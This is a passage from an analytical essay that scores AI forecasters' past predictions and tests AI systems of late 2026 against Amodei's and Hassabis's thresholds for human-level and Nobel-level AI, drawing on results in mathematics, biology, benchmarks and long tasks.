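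Better data are most useful for predicting what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", progress that comes from work and money. They are much less useful for predicting insights. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, because nobody could sensibly predict when it would be proved. Amodei's argument from scaling laws is mostly about grind, while Hassabis's "missing ingredients" may need insight. If Hassabis is right, today's forecasters have less of an advantage over Simon than their charts suggest.

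Amodei's premise that AI's skill at research will carry over to other work resembles the early researchers' mistake about chess. They saw a machine do something that only clever people could do, and assumed that the rest of intelligence would follow. Amodei assumes less than those who generalized from checkers, because today's systems already do many kinds of work, but this premise is the part of his argument that history gives the most reason to doubt.

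### How much to discount

One way to set the discount is to mix each forecast with a crude estimate that uses only history. AI research began in 1956, and 70 years have passed without human-level AI. A version of Laplace's rule, applied to years, gives a chance of m / (70 + m + 1) that human-level AI arrives in the next m years, or about 3% for two years and 7% for five. This estimate leaves out all progress in AI since 1956, so it is far too low to use alone.

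| Forecast, as of January 2026 | No discount | History gets a quarter of the weight | History gets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, by the end of 2030 | 50% | 39% | 28% |
| Amodei, read as 80% by the end of 2027 | 80% | 61% | 41% |
| Amodei's own "50/50", read as by the end of 2027 | 50% | 38% | 26% |

A weight of a quarter seems about right for a forecaster who gives reasons that outsiders can check, and a half for someone who gives a date without reasons and has no record of resolved forecasts. These weights are judgments, and there is little better evidence for them. A later Open Philanthropy review of long-range forecasts on all subjects found that many were too vague to score and few included probabilities.

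Readers should apply the discount for early failures only once. Because of what happened with chess, some will have already lowered the odds that skill at AI research will carry over to other work. They have already accounted for much of what those failures show, so they should give history less than a quarter of the weight.

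## Score the forecasts made since 2022

The recent record of people who forecast AI today is better evidence of their accuracy than the failed forecasts of the 1960s. Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until its date passes or the event happens. But the same people have predicted many smaller milestones, such as a medal in a contest, a company's revenue, or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). These predictions have dates and numbers, and many of the dates have passed.

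Short-term forecasts can be used to test forecasts of human-level and Nobel-level AI because both depend on how fast AI improves. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 should expect more progress by 2026 than someone who expects it in 2060. If AI improves more slowly than the first forecaster expected, the 2030 date becomes less plausible.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote the broadest review of these predictions, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that over the previous 18 months, forecasts by superforecasters and the public were much too slow, those by experts were less slow, and those by company leaders were slightly too fast. "Too slow" means that AI progressed faster than the forecaster expected. The table combines some of his figures with results from other sources.

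| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Maths Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Gold in July 2025 | Much too slow |
| XPT specialists, 2022 | Maths Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Gold in July 2025 | Much too slow |
| ESPAI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 | September 2026 | 28 years too slow |
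| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% chance | Solved in 2026, official ruling to come | Probably too slow |
| LEAP panel, 2025 | FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Over 60 points too low |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Almost certainly too slow |
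| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least five months too slow |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Under one point |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| AI Digest respondents | Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
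| *AI 2027* scenario | Overall pace of progress | 100% | 65%, later revised to 75% | Too fast |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | Anthropic's own code by January 2026 | Months too fast |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | During 2025 | Graders disagree | Unclear |
| Musk, late 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | By the end of 2025 | Did not happen | Too fast |
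| Hassabis, early 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | About mid-2026 | September 2026, by OpenAI | A few months too fast |

### Panels and surveys

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Four of those 38 were about AI performance, one on the maths Olympiad and three on language-model benchmarks. The superforecasters gave the actual outcomes of these four an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%.

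Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The specialists were further off. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule.

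In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. The survey's 2023 median for HLMI was 2047, so the two medians imply that machines will be able to do every task about seven years before they solve such a problem. The respondents differed between the two years, but the 2054 date looks more like a quick guess than a considered view.

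LEAP's experts came closer, giving a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that they gave a 60% chance by 2040. Seventeen forecasters gave similar odds on a stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which required the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. Their median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) list the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis among those that mathematicians resolved with AI's help in 2026.

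The LEAP question is still officially open. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that it resolves only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts a solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and in the only case so far it took seven. Mayland therefore gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. His 2% will almost certainly earn an excellent Brier score, although AI solved a problem more than a year before that deadline. Todd calls his own forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", but if he was answering the same question, it will score better under the official rules than that suggests.

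Some of the panel's 80% for "not by 2030" may therefore reflect doubts about paperwork rather than about AI's abilities. Paperwork can't explain the low forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems with checkable answers. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most of the others, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had passed that by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, his forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year early.

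The panel still forecast too little progress in spring 2026, though it had much more evidence by then. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That increase was already 84% of the rise experts expected by December.

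The experts also gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. That takes about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the slower of METR's two trends, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts must have either expected progress to slow sharply or given the trend little thought.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

AI Digest's respondents did much better on benchmarks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI shows that their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The medians were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests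 hacking.

The forecasters had some luck with the timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Without that month's news, the forecast would have been a year too slow instead of very accurate.

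The respondents were less accurate about the world outside benchmarks. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem (2%, against an actual 0.6%). They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. Three of these questions resolved, all "yes", and the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's accuracy.

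*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found in February that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, a change that the scenario places 13 months after publication would take 20 months. The scenario has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. If the pace stays constant, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65%, or from about August 2027 to late 2028 at 75%.

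The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet of every prediction, so readers can examine the choices that affect the figure. Averaging by category gave 58–66% in February, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75–84%. For time horizons, progress was at 1.04 times the pace of the curve their model implied, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Some of the shortfall also comes from lowering their estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, rather than from anything that happened afterwards.

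*AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where AI made only a fifth of the predicted gain by mid-2025, and underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, and I think that's fair because its main fault is predicting progress too early.

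### Company leaders

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reports the 90% forecast as covering all code produced anywhere. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, marks the 90% forecast as a miss.

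Sources disagree about how badly he missed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) charitably read the forecast as covering only Anthropic's code and still doubted, seven months after he made it, that it had come true. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's Claude Code, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If both are right, the forecast came true for Anthropic between one and five months late. No good measurement exists for the world's code. Daring Fireball had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to mock it, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines by then.

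Sam Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss too. But *AI 2027* predicted that coding AIs would work more like employees in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that fairly accurate, citing Claude Code's revenue of over $500 million a year by September. They also say that agents for everyday errands struggled to attract users. Altman was roughly right about programmers and wrong about most other workers, but "join the workforce" is too vague to settle whether his forecast was a hit or a miss.

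Elon Musk's forecast is the clearest failure. Gizmodo reports that in late 2024 he expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. "More intelligent" has no agreed test, but AI at the end of 2025 still had gaps that any reasonable test of general intelligence would detect.

Hassabis made a better forecast that few people mention. Mayland recalls that in early 2025 Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Later press reports suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved that problem in September 2026, about two months later than he had suggested. Hassabis was wrong about which company would do it, but he was far closer than the surveyed researchers. Mayland gave the remark more weight than anything else in his own forecast, which is why his 40% for 2030 was twice the panel's median.

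### Were most forecasters too slow?

Todd suggests that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code and Hassabis's about mathematics fit this rule, but Musk's may not. A few forecasts that people remember because they were bold can't establish a rule this precise.

The rule is also ambiguous for longer forecasts. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei forecast AI better than humans at everything in one to two years. If AI can take up to three times as long as leaders forecast, that means January 2027 to January 2032. If it can arrive up to a year late, the range is January 2027 to January 2029. Six-month forecasts can't be used to choose between these readings, because tripling six months and adding a year both give 18 months.

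A more serious problem with comparing the groups is that a forecast of when something will happen can be resolved early only if it happens early. If a researcher said 2054, her date could already have proved too late by the end of 2026, but nobody can show that it was too early until after 2054. Leaders give dates a year or two away, so their overoptimistic forecasts fail quickly and in public. Even if everyone were equally accurate, the forecasts resolved by now would tend to make researchers' dates look too late and leaders' dates look too early.

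Questions with a fixed date avoid this bias, because they resolve whether progress is fast or slow. LEAP's questions on FrontierMath and time horizons have fixed dates, as do all of AI Digest's benchmark questions. Even on these questions, LEAP's forecasters predicted much slower progress than occurred. AI Digest's forecasters, who expected unusually fast progress, were about right on average. So the evidence still supports Todd's conclusion about experts and superforecasters, but there is much less evidence for his conclusion about leaders.

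The result also depends on when the forecasts are scored. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. It didn't, and a review that month would have found the optimists' forecasts too fast. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she was guessing over 100 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she pointed out that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

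### Benchmarks and the economy

People who write forecasting questions favor benchmarks because anyone can check the score. They tend to choose ones that AI has just begun to solve, and AI companies then work hard to improve on them. Scores also rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. In the quick stretch, a forecaster whose timing is off by a year can be off by 60 points. Todd says he made this mistake because he hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Errors in months or years are easier to compare than errors in points.

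Economic forecasts have a mixed record. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament in which forecasters underestimated benchmarks but overestimated other signs of progress, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. More recently, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI revenue. Todd adds that most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, although companies are buying a great deal of AI.

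Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work, even inside AI companies. He compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are over 110. At a ratio of 33, an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to about 15 minutes of a company's own research.

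This conflicts with the scenario's good score on time horizons, which was based on METR's benchmark. The way the companies measured their tasks and the extrapolation itself may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat a correct benchmark forecast as a correct forecast about research, which Amodei's self-improvement loop depends on.

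### From milestones to human-level AI

To estimate how much these results should change your trust in a forecaster's date for human-level AI, suppose you trusted the XPT's specialists and superforecasters equally in 2022. The specialists gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Your trust in the specialists rises to 72% if you count the four outcomes as a single surprise, or to 98% if you treat them as four independent surprises and multiply. Better language models caused most of the outcomes, so they were far from independent, and the right figure is probably nearer 72%.

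That is trust in their forecasts of benchmarks. It carries over to human-level AI only if the same beliefs produced both forecasts, and the evidence for that is poor. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. (Epoch AI says the survey's HLMI meant every task, seemingly including robotics. That makes it a harder event than the version limited to mental tasks that AI Futures Project describes.)

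Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about how much a high score matters. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for dates decades away, differ importantly on how much high scores matter. Correct FrontierMath forecasts will not settle their argument, however many there are, and evidence about whether AI can run a long research project would be more useful.

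The superforecasters' long-range dates still deserve less weight than they did in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. They gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the specialists gave 9%. If the superforecasters chose 1% partly because they expected slow progress on tests like the Olympiad, one of their reasons no longer holds. They may have had others, such as doubts about robots or about Bostrom's standards.

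Skill at forecasting what AI can do may not extend to forecasting how people respond to it. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds it mostly right about technology, including chatbots, agents and the size of training runs, but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Kokotajlo expected, for example, a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* likewise had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the laboratories still compete. How people respond also affects when Nobel-level AI arrives, since a war over Taiwan, a new law or a decision by the leading companies to slow down could delay it by years. Extrapolating trends would not predict any of these events.

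### How forecasters changed their own dates

Most people who publish repeated forecasts of AGI moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. During 2025 many moved them later again. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved later, but Todd did not. Between January and April 2026, the well-known forecasters who changed their dates moved them earlier.

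Hassabis's forecast changed in the same way. He shortened it from about ten years in autumn 2024 to three to five in January 2025, then lengthened it to five to ten at Davos and shortened it again during 2026.

Greenblatt's explanation for 2025 is that progress was good but brought no big jump. He estimated that METR's time horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. So forecasters moved their dates later in a year when AI was improving faster than its long-run average, because some of them had expected even faster progress.

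LEAP's panelists changed their views much less. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, even though AI had far exceeded their forecasts on FrontierMath.

Swings like Kokotajlo's can look like a sign that a forecaster doesn't know what he is doing. There is a way to check. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability p and follows an event until it resolves, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to

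p × (1 − p)

For a forecaster who starts at 50%, the squared changes in the forecast should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question resolves. A change of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the sum, and a change of 30 points adds 0.09. A forecaster whose sum is regularly above the expected total is reacting to noise, and one whose sum is regularly far below it is ignoring news.

Kokotajlo's median of 2028 in April 2025 implies a probability of about 50% by the end of 2028. In early 2026 he gave 27% by the same date for AI that matches the best specialists, and by November he gave more than 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029. These aren't quite the same event, but if they were, his forecast would have fallen by about 23 points and then risen by about as much. The squares of those two changes add up to about 0.11, less than half of the 0.25 expected in total from a good forecaster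 who starts at 50%. His changes so far are compatible with good judgment, but falling and rising by that much twice more before 2029 would not be.

It is more worrying that so many people moved their forecasts in the same direction after the same few model releases. If you can predict that forecasters will move their dates earlier after the next impressive release, either they should move them now or the later change will be an overreaction.

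The size of these swings helps in judging the gap between Amodei and Hassabis, whose headline years in January 2026 were three years apart. Kokotajlo, who forecasts for a living and publishes his reasons, moved his median by almost that much within a year.

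## Test AI of late 2026 against each threshold

Amodei predicted that AI would reach his threshold in 2026 or 2027, so his forecast could come true at any time until the end of 2027. Hassabis gave a 50% chance that AI would reach his by the end of 2030. Neither named a judge, so readers have to use public evidence to decide whether AI has already reached either threshold.

Testing AI against a threshold is easier if you split the threshold into the parts its author listed. People who can't agree on whether "AGI" has arrived can often agree on whether an AI reads a diagram reliably. But to meet the threshold, a single system must have all the parts. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved a famous problem about fluids, Claude helped to prove a theorem about prime numbers, and a robot laboratory in Sweden studied yeast. A system that could do all of this would be a better scientist than any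 of the three.

For each result, it also matters who chose the problem, how much people steered the work, who checked the answer, and how many failed attempts went unreported.

### Mathematics and computer science

AI comes closest to Amodei's standard in mathematics. He asked for an AI that can prove unsolved theorems, and in 2026 AI proved hundreds. In May, an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem a colleague had suggested (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

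In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, shrinking and speeding up while its energy stays finite.

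About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at the same time, and they had a proof 88 hours after the first ones started. OpenAI's staff managed them closely:

- They chose the problem, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems.
- They told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a breakdown.
- When about 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, the staff gave that solution to the others and moved agents over from the remaining Millennium problems.
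- They used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

Research directors do this kind of work, and being able to judge which problems are ready to be solved is part of what makes someone a Nobel laureate. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* fairly credits both AI, in its headline, and "mathematicians at OpenAI", in the line below it.

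The source of the idea is disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. The proof uses an approach that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. OpenAI denies the allegations and says that neither its staff nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the two published it. Even on OpenAI's account, the company decided that the Millennium problems were worth an enormous effort because of the rumour. The rumour was wrong about Navier–Stokes, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem.

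In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day and found every step valid.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge was already combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right counterpart in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He expects one example to astonish other mathematicians. An older proof of a similar theorem relies on counting how many times a function vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers offer no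 obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating this by repeating one operation √X times for a sum of length X, so a sum over the first million numbers would need 1,000 repetitions.

Nobody knows whether Claude could have found the proof without Alpöge. When someone asked it earlier to settle the hypothesis, it failed and instead found a new, smaller result about the function at the centre of the hypothesis. Anthropic published that result in August. But the two attempts were months apart, so better models may explain the later success just as well as Alpöge's guidance does.

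The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo also has a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to about 900 pages and was written without AI. He says it still has problems. If it holds up, at least one person could prove the hypothesis in 2026, which would make Claude's achievement just as impressive but a little less superhuman.

The most independent piece of work got less publicity, perhaps because it is harder to explain. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and for decades researchers found only slight improvements. Many assumed that a substantially faster method was impossible. They assumed the same about finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska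 Williams, 2026) refutes both assumptions by reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent alone saves about 1% of the steps, which is too little to matter in practice. The result is important because computer scientists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard.

An unreleased Claude model found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic methods that depend on a related problem being hard. Instead, the model found a faster way to solve the problem. It used 16 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and had no human input during the session. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion tokens, roughly 8,000 times as many.

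People still contributed a great deal. The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, and it reaches 3SUM through "reductions", recipes for turning one problem into another. Researchers had spent years building these reductions to show that other problems must be hard if 3SUM is. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified the algorithm, strengthened it and worked out further consequences. They say they had tried similar approaches without success, so this is an unusually direct comparison in which the AI did better than leading experts.

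One objection to all these results is that companies announce their successes but not their failures. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem in September and solved one, although it soon moved agents off the others. The objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for, so nobody chose it afterwards to make AI look good. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that until November you could still wonder whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

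I think AI meets Amodei's standard for solving mathematical problems. The evidence is much weaker for posing problems, which Hassabis considers harder, because people had posed every question above before an AI answered it. Claude showed some ability to notice a more valuable question than the one in its prompt when it moved from cryptography to 3SUM, but that question was already famous.

### Natural science

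The best-known AI discovery in biology came from Anthropic in September. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers set about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database. Working mostly on their own, the agents found a system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's experts don't yet know what the system does.

The history of CRISPR suggests that what Anthropic's agents have done is still far from earning a Nobel Prize. In 1987, Japanese researchers noticed strange repeated sequences in the DNA of a bacterium and didn't know what they were for. Twenty years later, other scientists showed that the repeats help bacteria fight viruses. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012 and won the chemistry prize for it in 2020. The agents' work resembles the 1987 discovery, though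 they did it very quickly.

Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement was also controversial. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes the objection that AI companies present their systems as discoverers when they are tools, like microscopes, and that new knowledge comes from people working together with a growing set of tools. This is a good argument about who deserves credit, but it is less useful for judging a threshold because microscopes don't decide where to look.

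Other systems are more involved in laboratory work. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes Eve, a robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Researchers there have added language models and automated reasoning so that Eve can identify questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and interpret the results with minimal human help. Of these examples, Eve comes closest to carrying out a whole cycle of research, but it studies one of the best-understood organisms in biology.

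Two teams of AI agents featured in *Nature* this year, Google's Co-Scientist and a system called Robin, proposed new uses for existing drugs against leukaemia and an eye disease, and the drugs worked in tests on cells (Clinical Laboratory International, 2026). Most treatments that work in cells never reach patients. By contrast, the malaria drug artemisinin had saved millions of lives by the time Tu Youyou won a Nobel Prize for it in 2015.

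There is less to report from physics and chemistry. The Navier–Stokes proof is a mathematical theorem about equations used in physics. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the proof shows a limit of the model and doesn't predict anything a physicist could see in a tank of water.

Zitnik (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biology lags behind mathematics because its experiments are slow, a problem Hassabis also mentioned at Davos, and because each one gives only part of the answer. AI's major results in mathematics over the past year have done little to change this.

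Slow experiments hold back human biologists too, so the lack of a great AI discovery in biology is only weak evidence that AI can't make one. But slow experiments aren't a reason to count this part of the threshold as met.

### Why not wait for a Nobel Prize?

Waiting for an AI to win a Nobel Prize would be a poor test of Amodei's threshold, even though he uses laureates as his standard.

The Nobel Prize usually comes years after the work it recognises. Charpentier and Doudna waited eight years, which is quick. Peter Higgs predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and won in 2013. If an AI did prize-winning work today and the committee took eight years to recognise it, the award would come in 2034, long after the dates in both forecasts.

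There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, the field where AI is strongest. The science prizes go only to people, with at most three sharing each one. Hassabis shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, so the committee has already rewarded people for a discovery that depended on an AI they built. If a future AI did most of the thinking behind a discovery, the prize could still go to its owners.

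The Nobel committee has also passed over great work. Einstein won for explaining the photoelectric effect, not for relativity, so an AI that passed Hassabis's Einstein test by deriving relativity would have matched a discovery that didn't win the prize.

Finally, winning a single prize would not show breadth. Amodei's threshold is an AI that beats laureates in most fields, and human laureates can be very weak outside their own. A fairer test would compare an AI's work with prize-winning work in each field separately, whether or not the AI won a prize.

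### Easy questions and long tasks

AI's failures at easy tasks matter as much for these thresholds as its successes. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. The models averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every close variant of a question.

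The difference between those scores is more worrying than either score alone. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, it would score 97% both ways, and users could learn what to avoid. A drop to 86% means that the model sometimes fails questions it usually gets right, so nobody knows in advance which answers to check. (The exam probably makes models look worse than they are in everyday use, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.)

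Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. This weakness is a problem for both forecasts, because Amodei requires an AI to use video and a computer screen better than the most capable humans, and Hassabis rules out "jagged" systems, which would include a model that proves great theorems but misreads a picture.

The evidence on long tasks is mixed. Amodei's threshold requires an AI that can work alone for hours, days or weeks. METR's time horizon at 80% success was about three hours in the spring, and Todd, writing in October, thought it was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year, which is still far short of a week's work.

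Yet the 3SUM session looks like days of independent work. If the model wrote about 40 tokens a second, 16 million tokens would take four and a half days. This is compatible with METR's figure, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds and the 3SUM session was one success. METR's figure would matter more to someone who wanted an AI to run a project without supervision.

The scale of the Navier–Stokes effort came more from the number of agents than from how long each one worked. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 hours, or about 440 human working years, but no agent could have worked for more than four days. Staff also redirected the agents several times.

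That effort gives some idea of speed and numbers, which few people discuss although Amodei included them in his definition. Dividing 130 billion tokens among 10,000 agents over 88 hours gives about 40 tokens, or 30 words, per agent per second. A fast typist types about one word a second. People think faster than they type, so this comparison overstates AI's advantage, but the ratio of about 30 is within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed.

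He also wants the hardware that trained the model to be able to run millions of copies. Ten thousand is 1% of a million. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Siegler, so to run a million copies, each chip would have to run ten. At 40 tokens a second per copy, that is 400 tokens a second per chip. This is plausible for an efficient model, but the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than Astra and may need more computing power per token.

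The same effort is evidence about continual learning, one of the abilities Hassabis thinks AI still lacks. When agents made progress, staff collected the insights and put them into new prompts. When OpenAI had a better-trained version of the model, staff switched the agents to it. A human research team would have learned from its own work as it went along. Good notes and frequent retraining evidently achieved the same result for a four-day project, but it is less clear that they would be enough for a job lasting years.

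### Has AGI already arrived?

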